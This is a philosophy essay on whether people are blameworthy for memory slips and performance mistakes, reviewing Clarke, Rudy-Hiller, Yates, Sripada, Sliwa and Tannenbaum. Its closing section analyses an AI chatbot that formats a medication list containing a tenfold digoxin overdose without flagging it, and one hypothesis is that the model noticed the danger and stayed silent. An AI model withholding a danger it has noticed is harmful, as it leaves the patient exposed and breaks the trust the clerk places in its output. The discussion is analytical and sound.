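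Rudy-Hiller points out, however, that the fans' blame isn't moral. Gunnar Björnsson, whom Clarke quotes, calls it "skill blame". You might be annoyed with yourself for failing to solve a puzzle or remember a name, but guilt and indignation would be out of place. Björnsson thinks moral blame is appropriate only when a failure comes from caring too little about what matters morally. If he is right, Annie's friend can call her a careless cook but has no grounds to resent her.

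Clarke replies that the people in his cases, unlike someone who fails a maths quiz, have killed or seriously injured someone. But serious harm doesn't by itself make the failure behind it a moral one. Clarke wouldn't blame an attentive person for dropping a vase, and presumably still wouldn't if the vase broke someone's foot. So he has to rely on his claim that Annie's failure, unlike clumsiness, is a fault of will.

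Julie Tannenbaum goes further than Björnsson and denies that such people do anything wrong. On her view, someone like Bob fails to meet an obligation, but he doesn't act wrongly or deserve blame if no blameworthy trait led to the failure. He may owe the neighbour compensation, and it is appropriate for him to feel bad, but not guilty. Clarke asks us to consider the neighbour's point of view. She had a claim on Bob not to expose her to a dangerous dog, and he failed to respect that claim even though he had all the information he needed to see that another decision was better. This is a persuasive case that Bob wronged her, but it doesn't show that he is blameworthy, because people can have excuses for wronging someone.

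### Rudy-Hiller's argument for a full excuse

Rudy-Hiller has argued on both sides of this question. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, he criticised volitionists for understanding control too narrowly and proposed a capacitarian account of it. In 2019 he argued that capacitarianism fails for slips and that people are typically not blameworthy for them. He defines a slip as a wrong that someone of good will does because she fails to recall or notice something relevant. She has no obvious excuse, and the precautions of a reasonably prudent person wouldn't have prevented the failure.

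His argument, which Yates discusses in *Blameworthiness, slips, and the obvious need to pay enough attention* (2023), has roughly these steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a wrong only if it was reasonable to expect her to avoid it.
2. It is reasonable to expect someone to avoid a slip only if she was aware of the risk that her memory or attention would fail, and knew how to prevent this.
3. People who slip typically lack this awareness.
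4. So it is typically unfair to blame them.

Capacitarians usually accept the first step, so the dispute is about the second. Rudy-Hiller thinks people control their minds by managing their attention, and that they can't do this well unless they know when they need to. Suppose Annie is at the stove, worrying about the time. She has the capacity to think of the allergy, but she has no sign that she is overlooking anything. Expecting her to snap out of her worry and remember means expecting her to make the effort "magically", as Yates puts it, borrowing from James Montmarquet.

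The third step depends on how people learn about such risks. Rudy-Hiller thinks they learn from similar situations they have been in, so if Annie had never forgotten a guest's allergy, she was entitled to trust her memory, as people ordinarily do. Amaya and Doris had argued that the parent who forgets a child in the car was able to remember, because the parent had done so easily on other days. Rudy-Hiller replies that the parent had arranged the trip in advance on those days. Remembering the child on a planned trip doesn't show that remembering would be just as easy after an unexpected change of plan. This is a good objection to inferring a capacity from past success, since an ability that works in one situation may not work in another that looks similar.

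Rudy-Hiller could still blame Annie if she had already made a guest ill by forgetting an allergy, because she would have known about the risk and done nothing about it. He is concerned only with the kind of blame that a person deserves for what she has done. He suggests that people who think Annie is to blame may be responding to something else, for example that she caused the harm, failed as a host or owes her friend compensation. She could have a duty to pay her friend's medical bills without deserving his resentment. Rudy-Hiller admits that this explanation of our judgements is speculative.

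Annie knew, as every adult does, that people often forget things, but this didn't tell her what she was about to forget, and nobody can take special precautions against every possible lapse. She could have taken one against this lapse, though, by leaving a note by the stove that said "no peanuts". If a reasonably prudent host would have done that, Annie's failure doesn't count as a slip in Rudy-Hiller's sense, and his argument doesn't excuse her. How many people his argument excuses therefore depends on how prudent we expect people to be.

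Rudy-Hiller's later work creates a further difficulty. In 2022, he again defended the capacitarian view, this time about negligence. In one of his examples, a forest ranger named Susan forgets to go to the post where she has to watch for fires during storms, and a wildfire spreads before anyone raises the alarm. He holds her directly blameworthy for forgetting, because she had the capacity and a fair opportunity to remember. This doesn't strictly contradict the 2019 argument, because he defines negligence as involving the breach of a duty of care, such as Susan's duty to be at her post, and his definition of slips excludes such breaches. But he also says that negligent people in his sense are never aware, at any relevant time, that they risk doing wrong. If Susan can be blameworthy without being aware of the risk, it is hard to see why Annie can't be, since she also had a duty to take care.

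### Yates on what was obvious

Yates agrees with Rudy-Hiller that an unused capacity isn't enough to make blame fair, but concludes that slips are nearly always blameworthy. Yates's view, accessibility internalism, holds that to be blameworthy, a person must meet the capacitarian conditions and also already be aware of the facts that make her act wrong. A stored belief can count as awareness if she could easily bring it to mind. Annie had stored beliefs about her friend's allergy and what was in the bottle, so she counts as aware of both.

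Yates adds this requirement because blaming people on capacitarian grounds sometimes seems unfair. In one example, a military commander's subordinates have murdered civilians, and a report of the crime lies at the bottom of a pile on his desk. Other urgent work keeps him from reading it in time. He could easily have read it, because he has recently got into the habit of starting with the reports at the bottom, and it is his job to know what his subordinates are doing. He seems to meet all the capacitarian conditions, but Yates thinks it would be wrong to blame him, because he never learned of the crime.

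A capacitarian could answer that a commander with so much urgent work either lacked a fair opportunity or did all that we could ask of him. This dispute matters little for performance mistakes, because the commander would have needed new information, not just a reminder.

Appealing to Annie's stored knowledge doesn't fully answer Rudy-Hiller, who can ask why she should have consulted it. Yates replies that it was also obvious to Annie that she needed to pay enough attention to achieve her goal of giving her friend a lunch he could eat. It was obvious to her how to do this too, for instance by thinking about the ingredients as she took them out. She wasn't thinking about either point, but if asked whether she needed to pay attention, she would have said "of course". Yates accepts that Annie was entitled to rely on her memory, but only to the extent that relying on it amounted to paying enough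 attention.

Yates argues that we often expect people to act on things that are obvious to them, even when they aren't thinking about those things. A man who cheats on his partner in the heat of the moment isn't excused just because he wasn't thinking about why cheating is wrong. Yates also quotes Philip Robichaud, who says we can reasonably expect drivers to check their mirrors before changing lanes, whether or not they are consciously thinking that they should.

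The comparison with the unfaithful man is weak because he knows he is cheating, which gives him an occasion to think about whether he should, while Annie doesn't know she is about to make her friend ill. The driver is more like her, because a driver who forgets to check the mirrors isn't weighing anything either. But drivers have made checking their mirrors a habit through practice, and Annie had no such habit for one guest's allergy. Yates admits that, given what is on a person's mind when she slips, she can't intentionally avoid the slip, and that avoiding it takes some luck. Yates thinks this may reduce her blame but doesn't remove it.

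The word "enough" is also a problem. Yates defines enough attention as the amount that would guarantee success unless something extraordinary happened. Nothing extraordinary happened to Annie, so Yates infers from her failure that she paid too little attention. This inference works only if some amount of attention rules out mistakes in ordinary circumstances, and Chandra Sripada's work gives us reason to doubt that any amount does.

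### Fei's four errors

Sripada's *The Fallibility Paradox* (2019) objects to theories on which people are responsible for an action only if it came from a psychological process that responds to reasons. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's well-known version, the process must regularly recognise good reasons for acting differently, and must act on them in at least one possible situation. Clarke says that his capacitarian view is closely related to theirs. Murray and Vargas say that Amaya and Doris also explain competence in terms of processes that respond to reasons, so Sripada's objection threatens *No Excuses* as well.

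Sripada imagines Fei, who is doing 1,000 trials of the Stroop task, in which she has to name the colour of a word's ink and resist reading the word. She cares about animals, and doing well on the task serves this value. She is deeply committed to doing her best and tries equally hard on every trial, but she makes four errors.

Participants typically make errors on 5 to 10% of trials in which the word and the ink color conflict. They make fewer errors when paid for accuracy, but almost nobody gets every trial right in a long experiment, and very high rewards often make people do worse.

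Psychologists can explain why some errors remain. In a common model of such tasks, a person's response moves over a short time toward either reading the word or naming the ink color, until it reaches one. Attention pushes the response strongly toward naming the color, but random noise in the brain can push it either way at any moment. With enough attention, the person nearly always answers correctly, but occasionally the noise pushes her to the wrong answer even though she is trying as hard as ever.

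The process behind Fei's answers is extremely reliable, so she meets the condition of responding to reasons on every trial, including the four she gets wrong. Sripada assumes that she also meets every other condition for responsibility, so the theory implies that she is responsible for the four errors. This is paradoxical because people can't help making rare errors in a task like this, and it seems wrong to hold Fei responsible for something she is powerless to prevent. Some philosophers apply the condition to the whole person rather than to a particular process, but Sripada argues that this makes little difference.

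Fei had little chance of a perfect score. Four errors in 1,000 trials is an error rate of 0.4%, so she had a 99.6% chance of getting any one trial right. If the trials were independent, her chance of getting all 1,000 right was 0.996 to the power of 1,000, or about 1.8%.

"Powerless" is therefore a slight exaggeration for a run of this length, since about one in 55 people as good as Fei would get a perfect score by luck. If errors came in clusters, perfect scores would be somewhat more common. But no effort she could make would have made a perfect score likely. Halving her error rate would have raised the probability to only about 13.5%. For an even chance, she would have needed an error rate of about one in 1,440 trials instead of one in 250. Over 10,000 trials at her actual rate, the chance of a perfect score is practically zero.

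### Avoiding one error and avoiding them all

The calculation is about the whole run, whereas capacitarians blame people for particular failures. "Fei could have avoided this error" may be true of each of her four errors, since she had a 99.6% chance of getting that trial right, but it doesn't follow that she could have avoided all of them. Sripada cites Henry Kyburg, known for a similar puzzle about lotteries. If 1,000 people each hold one ticket in a fair lottery, it is reasonable to believe of each person that she will lose, but not that they will all lose.

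A capacitarian can therefore say that we would be blaming Fei for an error on, say, the 312th trial, which she could have got right, rather than for failing to be perfect. This distinction blocks one version of the paradox, in which the near certainty of failing at some point excuses each failure. Suppose an accountant resists 99.6% of temptations to steal from her clients. Over 1,000 temptations, she too has only about a 1.8% chance of a clean record, but we wouldn't excuse her thefts on that ground.

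But the accountant knowingly chose to steal on those four occasions and not on the others. Fei did nothing differently on her four bad trials, and her errors came from noise. "She could have avoided this error" means only that Fei's ability usually produces the right answer, not that she could have done anything more. If blame is fair only when the person could have done more, the distinction doesn't help the capacitarian.

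Clarke notes that we take credit for our successes even when luck is on our side, and he doesn't see why we should refuse blame when it isn't. Applied to Fei, this would mean that if she deserves credit for the 996 correct answers, she should also accept blame for the four errors. However, her effort seems to be what deserves the most credit, and it was the same on all 1,000 trials. We could treat her successes and failures alike by giving her equal credit for every trial.

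Capacitarians have a better reply if they follow Murray and measure vigilance by effort. "She should have noticed" would then mean that she was less vigilant than others could reasonably demand. Fei was as vigilant as anyone could reasonably demand, so she isn't blameworthy, even though she could have avoided each error. But then Annie's lapse alone doesn't show that she is to blame. If she was also that vigilant and still forgot, she has the same excuse as Fei. Capacitarians could still blame people for many lapses, but only when those people were less vigilant than others could reasonably demand.

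Clarke's theory suggests another way to excuse Fei without excusing Annie. Fei intended to name the ink and was acting on that intention on every trial, but the wrong word came out. This resembles dropping a vase, which Clarke counts as a pure performance error. Annie's plan to avoid peanuts never became active at the stove. The reminder test separates the cases in the same way, because reminding Fei to "name the ink" would have told her nothing she wasn't already thinking about. Sripada describes Fei's errors as quite similar to the slips Amaya discusses, but the two differ in this respect.

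The difference may not be enough to defend Clarke's view, because we can restate the paradox for memory. If a very conscientious person has 1,000 occasions to remember something important and a 0.4% chance of forgetting each time, she too has only about a 1.8% chance of never forgetting. If random noise decides which occasions she forgets, she seems to have the same excuse as Fei.

Whether people remember a plan probably isn't entirely random. Cues have a large effect, and people can often arrange their own. Annie could have left a note by the stove, whereas Fei had no comparable way to get the 312th trial right. So a forgetful person could often have done more to remember, although she may have had to do it earlier.

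### Whether a different process caused the errors

Someone who wants to excuse Fei could also deny that the same process produced all her answers. Perhaps careful attention to the ink produced the 996 correct ones, and a habit of reading words produced the four errors. The habit doesn't respond to her reasons for naming the ink's color. If it caused the errors, she doesn't meet the condition for responsibility on those trials, and the paradox disappears.

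Sripada thinks this is implausible. The trials are nearly identical and Fei tries equally hard on each, so it is natural to think the same process is at work throughout. The psychological model supports this, because a single noisy process can produce both right and wrong answers. Fischer says very little about how to tell one process from another, so his theory doesn't settle the matter.

A defender of the reply could say that the processes differ because the correct answers express Fei's goals and values while the errors conflict with them. Sripada answers that this gives up the original theory by making responsibility depend on whether an action expresses what the person values, which is the kind of view he favours. On that view, Fei isn't responsible for the errors because they go against everything she cares about in the task.

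If a habit of reading excuses Fei, a habit of frying chicken in peanut oil should also excuse Annie. The case for two processes is even stronger for the parent who forgets a child in the car, since Diamond hypothesizes that separate brain systems handle plans and habits. So capacitarians who want to blame people for slips can't excuse Fei on the ground that habit took over.

### What each side has to deny

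Three claims about Fei can't all be true:

- She should have got each of the four trials right, and had the capacity and a fair opportunity to do so.
- Anyone who meets these conditions and fails, in a way that matters morally, is blameworthy.
- Fei isn't blameworthy for her errors.

Sripada rejects the second claim, so he has to accept that caring people aren't responsible for forgetting either, unless their lapses express something they value. This conflicts with Murray and colleagues' finding that people still blame Randy when they know he cared. Sripada acknowledges that a complete defence of his view would have to answer their arguments, but he doesn't attempt one.

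A capacitarian could reject the third claim and blame Fei. This is consistent, but it makes people blameworthy for errors they make even after doing everything anyone could ask. It seems more plausible to reject the first claim and say that Fei only had to try hard enough, which Fei did. Clarke could instead restrict the second claim to faults of will, but he would have to show that random noise in memory is more of a fault than random noise in speech.

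The second step of Rudy-Hiller's argument is that we could reasonably expect Annie to remember only if she was aware of a risk of forgetting. Capacitarians have to deny this. Yates can accept that she needed some awareness, but has to deny that it must be a conscious thought or come from an earlier lapse. To keep his conclusion, Rudy-Hiller has to deny that people who blame Annie are right to resent her, and explain why the case of Susan the forest ranger is different.

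Rudy-Hiller's second step seems too strong. We can reasonably expect a host to think about what she feeds a guest she knows has an allergy, even if she has never made this mistake before. But Fei's case shows that someone can meet a reasonable expectation of care and still fail. To decide whether Annie is blameworthy, we would need to know how much attention she gave to the ingredients and whether she passed up an easy precaution, such as a note by the stove.

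## Whether lapses lessen blame without removing it

Attention comes in degrees, and blame for inattention may too. On the middle position, a person who slips is less blameworthy than one who knowingly does the same harm, but still blameworthy. Yates takes roughly this view of slips.

Much of the theory behind this position comes from philosophers' work on ignorance. Paulina Sliwa writes mainly about people who don't realise that what they are doing is wrong, and James Goodrich about people who are at fault for lacking information. Neither was responding to Amaya and Doris, and Sliwa's and Goodrich's ideas don't always apply to someone who knew and forgot.

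### Excuses of different strengths

Sliwa (2020), in *Excuse without Exculpation*, observes that most moral philosophers treat an excuse as something that removes blame entirely. She finds this puzzling because the excuses people offer come in degrees. For example, a debilitating migraine is a better excuse for missing a friend's birthday party than a slight headache.

Some philosophers defend the all-or-nothing view by pointing to forgiveness. Jeffrie Murphy thinks we can forgive only what has no excuse, and suggests that Jesus should have asked God to excuse those who "know not what they do" rather than forgive them. Sliwa replies that people often offer an excuse and ask for forgiveness together. Someone who stood up a friend may say the appointment completely slipped her mind and then ask to be forgiven. If the excuse had removed all the blame, there would be nothing left to forgive.

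Sliwa introduces the "normative footprint" of a wrong to explain what it means to be more or less to blame. A wrong can create duties to apologise and make amends, change what people may or should feel, and entitle the victim to withdraw trust or help. An excuse makes this footprint smaller. If you break a promise to bake a cake because you have to look after an ill toddler, you may owe your friend an apology but not an extra pan of brownies, and she may fairly be disappointed but not furious. We can rank versions of the same wrong by their footprints, but we can't put a number on blame this way, and we may not be able to tell whether one person is more to blame for a divorce than another is for mishandling a project at work.

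Sliwa keeps the wrong the same and varies the agent's state of mind. In her example, Anna, a journalist leaving for a dangerous region, asks a reliable friend whether she may deceive her family about where she is going. The friend mistakenly says yes, and Anna deceives them. She seems less to blame than if she had known the deception was wrong, but more to blame than if someone had slipped her a drug that made her psychotic, since in that case her family could hardly insist on an apology.

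Annie's friend would have a more serious complaint if she had remembered the allergy and used the oil anyway, and hardly any if someone had drugged Annie. This suggests that forgetting lessens Annie's blame, but not as much as being temporarily unable to act responsibly would.

Sliwa's general theory of excuses is less clear about Annie. In *The Power of Excuses*, she argues that an excuse shows that a wrong didn't come from the lack of a morally adequate intention at the moment of acting. An exhausted parent who snaps at a child may still intend to stay calm, but exhaustion keeps the parent from acting on that intention. Annie had planned to avoid peanuts. If she still intended to avoid them when she stood at the stove, and the intention merely failed to guide her, she has an excuse. But Sliwa denies an excuse to a man who takes a package from the bathroom closet, assumes it is sugar and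 stirs poison into someone's tea. Her reason is that he didn't intend to check the label, and Annie didn't intend to check at that moment either.

### Good motives with a bad history

Goodrich (2023), in *In Defense of Moderation*, imagines a lifeguard who leaves her training for ten minutes to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. She misses the instructions for resuscitating infants. Later she pulls a drowning infant from a pool and uses the adult procedure, and the infant dies. She is to blame for leaving the training, but is she also to blame for failing to save the infant?

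Holly Smith argues that the lifeguard isn't to blame. At the pool she was doing her best to save a life, and an earlier bad motive doesn't show that she still had one. Goodrich thinks she is to blame to some degree, and defends this by giving motives a different role. On this account, doing wrong is already a reason for blame, and a good motive is normally an excuse that disables this reason. The lifeguard's cigarette break weakens her excuse because it showed too little concern for the danger to someone's life, which is what makes her later failure wrong. The earlier motive can weaken the excuse without having caused the later act.

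Goodrich expresses this mathematically, but uses one symbol for both the strength of an excuse and the share of blame that survives it. Separating the two makes the idea easier to follow. Let *S* be the strength of the reason to blame someone for a wrong, and *E* the strength of her excuse, from 0 to 1. Her blameworthiness is then *S* × (1 − *E*). Suppose *S* is 10 and the lifeguard's good motive would normally excuse her completely, so that *E* is 1 and no blame remains. If the cigarette break reduces *E* to 0.7, her blameworthiness is 3. Goodrich suggests that the reduction depends on the risk she took. Her excuse would be weaker if she thought she had an even chance of missing lifesaving information than if she thought the chance was one in a thousand.

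This account works well for someone who knowingly neglects a precaution and later forgets. It also avoids one difficulty with tracing, since we can still blame her for the later wrong and not just for the earlier fault. But if Annie did nothing wrong before she started cooking, nothing weakens her excuse, and her good motive clears her completely. Goodrich's defence of partial blame for ignorance therefore doesn't support partial blame for an ordinary slip.

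Goodrich says that the first part of the theory, that wrongdoing is itself a reason for blame, is compatible with other accounts of excuses. A capacitarian could add that an excuse is also weaker if the person could easily have remembered. That would be enough to support the middle position, but it would be a new claim requiring its own argument.

### From reduced fault to reduced blame

A defender of the middle position could argue as follows:

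1. How blameworthy someone is for a harm depends on the quality of her will, on how difficult it was to do better, and on her opportunity to do so.
2. Someone who slips shows no ill will or lack of concern, and it may be difficult to remember something without a prompt.
3. She nevertheless had a fair opportunity to do better.
4. So she is less blameworthy than someone who knowingly does the same harm, but still blameworthy to some degree.

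The first premise fits ordinary practice. Nelkin (2016) notes in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* that in everyday life we assume people can be more or less blameworthy. Kelly's thief, who needs money to treat a sick child, is one example. Rudy-Hiller's and Sripada's arguments for a full excuse cast doubt on the third premise, which is the capacitarian claim.

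Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on how the factors combine. Suppose we crudely score the fault in a person's will and her opportunity to do better, each from 0 to 1. Reckless Annie scores 1 on both, while the Annie who slips scores 0 for her will and 1 for opportunity. If we add the scores, reckless Annie gets 2 and the Annie who slips gets 1, so she is less blameworthy but not blameless. If we multiply them, reckless Annie gets 1 and the Annie who slips gets 0, so she is blameless. The middle position requires something more like adding, so that a missed opportunity can make someone blameworthy without any fault in her will.

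Some philosophers would insist on something more like multiplying. Björnsson (2022) holds that moral blame requires caring too little, and that its degree depends partly on how far a person's responsiveness to moral values fell short. If Annie's will was as responsive as anyone could demand, the shortfall is zero and so is the blame. Someone who holds the middle position therefore has to reject this account rather than adjust it.

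The middle position also seems to conflict with Amaya and Doris, who say that performance mistakes have no excuse. If forgetting lessens blame, it is an excuse, although a weak one. But we could say instead that recklessness adds to the blame. Someone who slips would then deserve the ordinary blame for causing such harm when they could have avoided it, and reckless Annie would deserve more because she also gave her friend's safety too little weight. Amaya and Doris could accept this and still claim that a slip has no excuse. Either way, they would keep their more important conclusion, that people can be blameworthy without a moral defect.

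### Five versions of the same lunch

We can test the middle position by keeping the harm constant across five versions of the case. In each, Annie uses the peanut oil and her friend spends the night in hospital.

- **A known risk:** She remembers the allergy but is late, so she uses the oil and hopes for the best.
- **A neglected precaution:** She has twice forgotten what a guest couldn't eat. She thinks of leaving a note by the stove but can't be bothered, and then forgets the allergy.
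- **An ordinary day:** She has no such history, and simply forgets.
- **A sleepless night:** She forgets after sitting up until morning with a sick child.
- **A terrible accident:** She forgets minutes after seeing a car kill a cyclist outside her window.

The middle position ranks these in order, whereas stricter theories treat the last three alike:

| Version | Middle position | Blame requires a bad will (Arpaly, Björnsson) | Blame requires awareness of the risk (Rudy-Hiller) |
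|---|---|---|---|
| Known risk | Most blame | Blame | Blame |
| Neglected precaution | Less blame | Blame, if she cared too little to write the note | Blame |
| Ordinary day | Less again | None | None |
| Sleepless night | Little | None | None |
| Terrible accident | Very little or none | None | None |

Many of us would probably judge Annie more leniently after the accident than on an ordinary day. This suggests that she bears some blame on the ordinary day, since otherwise the accident couldn't reduce it. Murray and colleagues' finding that people treat stress as a partial excuse for forgetting supports the same conclusion. A critic could answer that the accident only makes us more confident that she cared, or that it affects how much of an apology she owes. But in this series we already know that she cared, so the first answer is not very convincing.

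It is hard to judge how much the sleepless night lessens Annie's blame. Tiredness makes it harder to remember, but a tired person usually knows that she is tired and can take extra care. In *The Power of Excuses*, Sliwa makes a similar point about someone who snaps at a colleague because she missed her coffee. If she knows how badly this affects her, she could have put off the conversation or kept some instant coffee in the house. Annie could likewise have asked her friend to check the ingredients. If she had stayed up all night watching films, knowing that she had to cook for him, she could even be more blameworthy than if she had forgotten on an ordinary day.

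After the accident, Annie has less chance to compensate, because the shock is sudden and may keep her from noticing that she is in no state to cook. If the shock leaves her without a fair opportunity to remember, the middle position implies that she isn't to blame at all. The position therefore allows a full excuse for some slips, but not for all of them.

Criminal law ranks culpability in a similar way. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, distinguishes people who act purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Killing purposely or knowingly is generally murder, killing recklessly is usually manslaughter, and killing negligently is a less serious crime called negligent homicide. Like the middle position, the Code treats inadvertence as less culpable without always excusing it. But negligence under the Code requires a gross departure from reasonable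 care, which many slips don't involve, and the category includes both people who forgot and people who never cared enough to think. Legal theorists also disagree about whether negligence belongs in the ranking. *Answering for Negligence* (2024) defends it as a basis for moral and criminal culpability, while *The Culpability of Negligence* (2011) argues that neither an unused capacity to notice a risk nor a defect of character is an adequate basis for blame. The Code shows that blame can be graded in practice, but it doesn't show that people who slip deserve blame.

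### Shiffrin on the seriousness of negligence

The middle position may seem too lenient to people who take carelessness seriously. In *The Moral Neglect of Negligence*, Shiffrin (2016) complains that lawyers and philosophers regularly play down negligence. Many of them seem to think it is much less significant than malice and, apart from its consequences, rather petty. Shiffrin thinks culpable negligence is a more significant wrong, even apart from its consequences, and that being non-negligent is an important virtue. She also challenges the rigid moral ranking that puts negligence near the bottom.

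It seems that inadvertent wrongs can be serious. A host who never bothers to ask guests about allergies may be worse than one who once tells a guest a small, spiteful lie, although only the lie is malicious. But Shiffrin's account of negligence stresses the agent's motives, so it applies more naturally to the indifferent host than to Annie. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, groups Shiffrin with Smith and Rosen as philosophers who link the wrong in such cases to something else about the agent. If nothing in Annie's motives or earlier conduct was at fault, Shiffrin's argument gives little reason to blame her more.

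Mukherji (2025), in *The moral status of institutional negligence*, builds on Shiffrin's account but argues that individual negligence is often only minimally blameworthy, while powerful institutions are much more culpable because they are better able to shape their own character, foresee consequences and distribute costs. This fits the idea that blame increases with opportunity. For example, a restaurant can print a guest's allergy on every order that goes to the kitchen, so it has less excuse than Annie for forgetting. Mukherji's claim is about negligence in general, however, and doesn't settle how much blame a slip deserves.

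### Whether the remaining blame is only regret

Another objection is that what remains after a slip isn't blame. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander, because he killed the child. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. If Annie's friend expects her to feel terrible and apologise, he may expect something similar, without holding anything against her.

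An example in Sliwa's *Excuse without Exculpation* raises a problem for her way of measuring blame. An investigator named Goldberg conducts a scrupulous inquiry but accuses an innocent man, Himmelfarb, whom a colleague has framed. Himmelfarb goes to prison. Sliwa thinks Goldberg is partly to blame, because he should feel deep sorrow and owes Himmelfarb help in clearing his name. But she also says that he needn't feel ashamed and doesn't deserve Himmelfarb's indignation. Goldberg therefore hardly seems blameworthy in the accountability sense, even though his wrong has left a footprint. Likewise, the footprint of Annie's slip doesn't by itself show that she is blameworthy in that sense.

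In *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, Tannenbaum (2018) discusses slips directly and rejects the middle position that they lessen blame without removing it. In her main example, Mary promises to pick up her neighbour from the airport. She leaves in plenty of time but takes the freeway, forgetting the previous day's announcement that construction was about to start. By the time she arrives, her neighbour has given up and taken an expensive taxi.

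Tannenbaum contrasts Mary with a nurse who is so confident of his memory that he doesn't write down a doctor's instructions. He misremembers them and gives a patient the wrong dose, and the patient has a seizure. The nurse means well, but he is blameworthy because his overconfidence is a fault. Mary has no such fault, since she has never forgotten a traffic announcement before. On Tannenbaum's view, she neither fulfilled nor violated her obligation. Like Bob, who let his son walk the dog, she did nothing wrong and deserves no blame.

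Tannenbaum objects to the view that Mary did wrong but deserves less blame than someone who broke the promise deliberately. The things that mitigate blame usually seem to undercut a person's agency, as overwhelming emotion does, and nothing like this happened to Mary. Tannenbaum also doesn't think that difficulty alone mitigates blame. It can be hard to resist cheating in an exam, but that doesn't make cheating less blameworthy. She also asks why difficulty, if it did reduce blame, would reduce it only partly.

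These objections are not decisive. A defender of the middle position can say that Mary deserves less blame because she had no bad motive, whether or not anything interfered with her agency. The exam is also a special case, because the student's own wish for a better grade makes it hard to be honest. Exhaustion after a night with a sick child is a different kind of difficulty, and we don't normally criticise people for it. Blame would be reduced only partly because difficulty comes in degrees, and remembering can be hard without being unreasonably hard.

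Tannenbaum's argument against guilt depends on her definition of wrongdoing. She thinks guilt is justified only if it is reasonable to believe that one did the wrong thing, and that a lapse without a fault behind it isn't wrong. She thinks Mary should instead feel that she failed her neighbour, a feeling she says we have no name for. But Sliwa thinks our obligations concern what we do, whatever our motives. On that view, both Mary and Annie did wrong, so Annie's guilt would rest on a true belief.

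This reply may seem to apply to the lorry driver too, because Sliwa thinks he also did wrong by killing the child. If doing wrong were enough to make guilt fitting, he should feel guilty as well. The better reason for treating Annie differently is that she had an opportunity he lacked. Her friend can say "But I told you", and nobody can say anything like that to the driver. The friend's remark sounds like a demand that Annie answer for what she did, not just an expression of sadness that it happened. Whether resentment is justified depends on whether she had a fair opportunity when nothing reminded her of the allergy. If she didn't, Tannenbaum's view is more plausible than the middle position.

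Tannenbaum's view may also cover fewer slips than it seems to. She defines a simple lapse as one whose causes are morally irrelevant, and she excludes lapses that happen because someone was absorbed in something else. If Annie forgot because she was worrying about the time, her lapse may not count. But Tannenbaum does include the case of the Irvine professor who left his son in the car. Although he was exhausted, she counts his lapse as long as he could still have remembered.

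### Apology, repair and precaution

Even if Annie isn't blameworthy, she can't just explain what happened and leave it at that. Tannenbaum compares Mary with Sue, who makes the same promise, remembers the construction and arrives on time. Mary owes her neighbour an apology, and she has to make it herself, even if a mutual friend has already told the neighbour about the freeway. If she had been obliged only to try, she would have done as well as Sue and would have nothing to apologise for. Similarly, Annie should apologise to her friend herself, though Tannenbaum leaves open exactly what else she must do to make amends.

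Accepting these duties is different from blaming oneself. Hieronymi (2022), in *Taking Responsibility, Defensiveness, and the Blame Game*, discusses Sliwa's example of John, who breaks a promise to attend a friend's event. He feels guilty but gets defensive when the friend brings it up. He blames himself without taking responsibility. Conversely, someone in Mary's position could do everything she owes her neighbour without thinking she deserves resentment.

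An apology for a slip usually includes an explanation, which can sound like an attempt to escape some of the blame. Sliwa thinks making excuses is incompatible with taking responsibility. Hieronymi disagrees, because a person may make an excuse to clear up a misunderstanding or to avoid accepting more responsibility than she should. If Annie says she forgot, her friend learns that she didn't knowingly risk his health. Her explanation is evasive only if she uses it to make her responsibility look smaller than she suspects it is, or if she doesn't care how large it is. Hieronymi adds that the two sides may need to talk to settle what someone owes, since they may see the events and the damage differently.

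People who have slipped may also have to take precautions. Tannenbaum thinks we need a backup plan when a life is at stake, but not for everything we have to remember. If someone set an alarm for every small errand, nothing would stand out as important, and she could still forget to check her reminders. The Irvine professor had a backup of sorts, since he would normally have seen his son when he took his briefcase out of the trunk, but he was so exhausted that he had stopped carrying it back and forth. He now urges other parents to put a diaper bag in the front seat whenever the baby is in the car.

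This duty concerns future conduct, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone was to blame for the first lapse. Annie now knows that she can forget an allergy even after changing the menu because of it, and that forgetting can put someone in hospital. If she invites the same friend again and doesn't even leave herself a note, she can no longer say she had no reason to distrust her memory.

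## Whether an AI's silence about harm is a performance mistake

Suppose a clerk at a clinic pastes a patient's medication list into a chatbot and asks for it as an alphabetical table. Someone has misplaced a decimal point, so the list gives the daily dose of digoxin, a heart drug, as 1.25 milligrams instead of 0.125. Taking that much every day could kill the patient. The chatbot returns the table with the 1.25 milligram dose and no comment. When the clerk asks whether anything in the table is dangerous, it answers at once that the digoxin dose looks ten times too high.

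Annie's lunch went wrong in a similar way, since she also had the fact she needed but didn't use it in time. But a model could leave out the dose for at least four reasons, and only one would make its silence a performance mistake.

### Four explanations of the silence

The model may have lacked the knowledge, though its correct answer makes this unlikely. Digoxin is well known for being easy to overdose on, so a model looking for something dangerous might pick it whatever the dose. If it would also have called 0.125 milligrams ten times too high, its answer was a lucky guess.

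Alternatively, the model could have stated the usual dose of digoxin if asked, but it did not use that knowledge when making the table. The task only required moving text into columns, so nothing prompted the model to recall the usual dose. This explanation fits the concept of a performance mistake, because the model failed to apply what it knew.

The model may also have noticed the error and said nothing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this one might have written that the dose looks high but the clerk only wants a table. It would then resemble the reckless Annie rather than the forgetful one.

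Finally, the model may have kept to the task because its developer trained it to or the clerk told it to. If the clerk had written "Return only the table", a silent model would have followed instructions. A developer can get the same result by rewarding answers that do only what the user asked. A typist under strict orders to copy documents without comment might be wrong to obey, but leaving the error in would not be a slip.

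This kind of training could stop a model from checking doses at all, or it could lead the model to check them without reporting errors, so the explanations can overlap. The model's responses to similar tables can help show whether its silence was unusual. It was if the model normally points out such errors, but not if its training keeps it silent about all of them.

Words such as "know" and "notice" need care when applied to a model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend separating what a system observably does from claims about the capacities behind it. Here, a model "knows" the usual dose if it reliably gives the right figure when asked, and it has "noticed" the error if it mentions the error in the reasoning it writes before answering. Neither implies that the model is conscious or worried about the patient. A person's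 lapse counts as a performance mistake only if she also cares enough, and whether a model has anything comparable to caring is a separate question.

### Reminding a model

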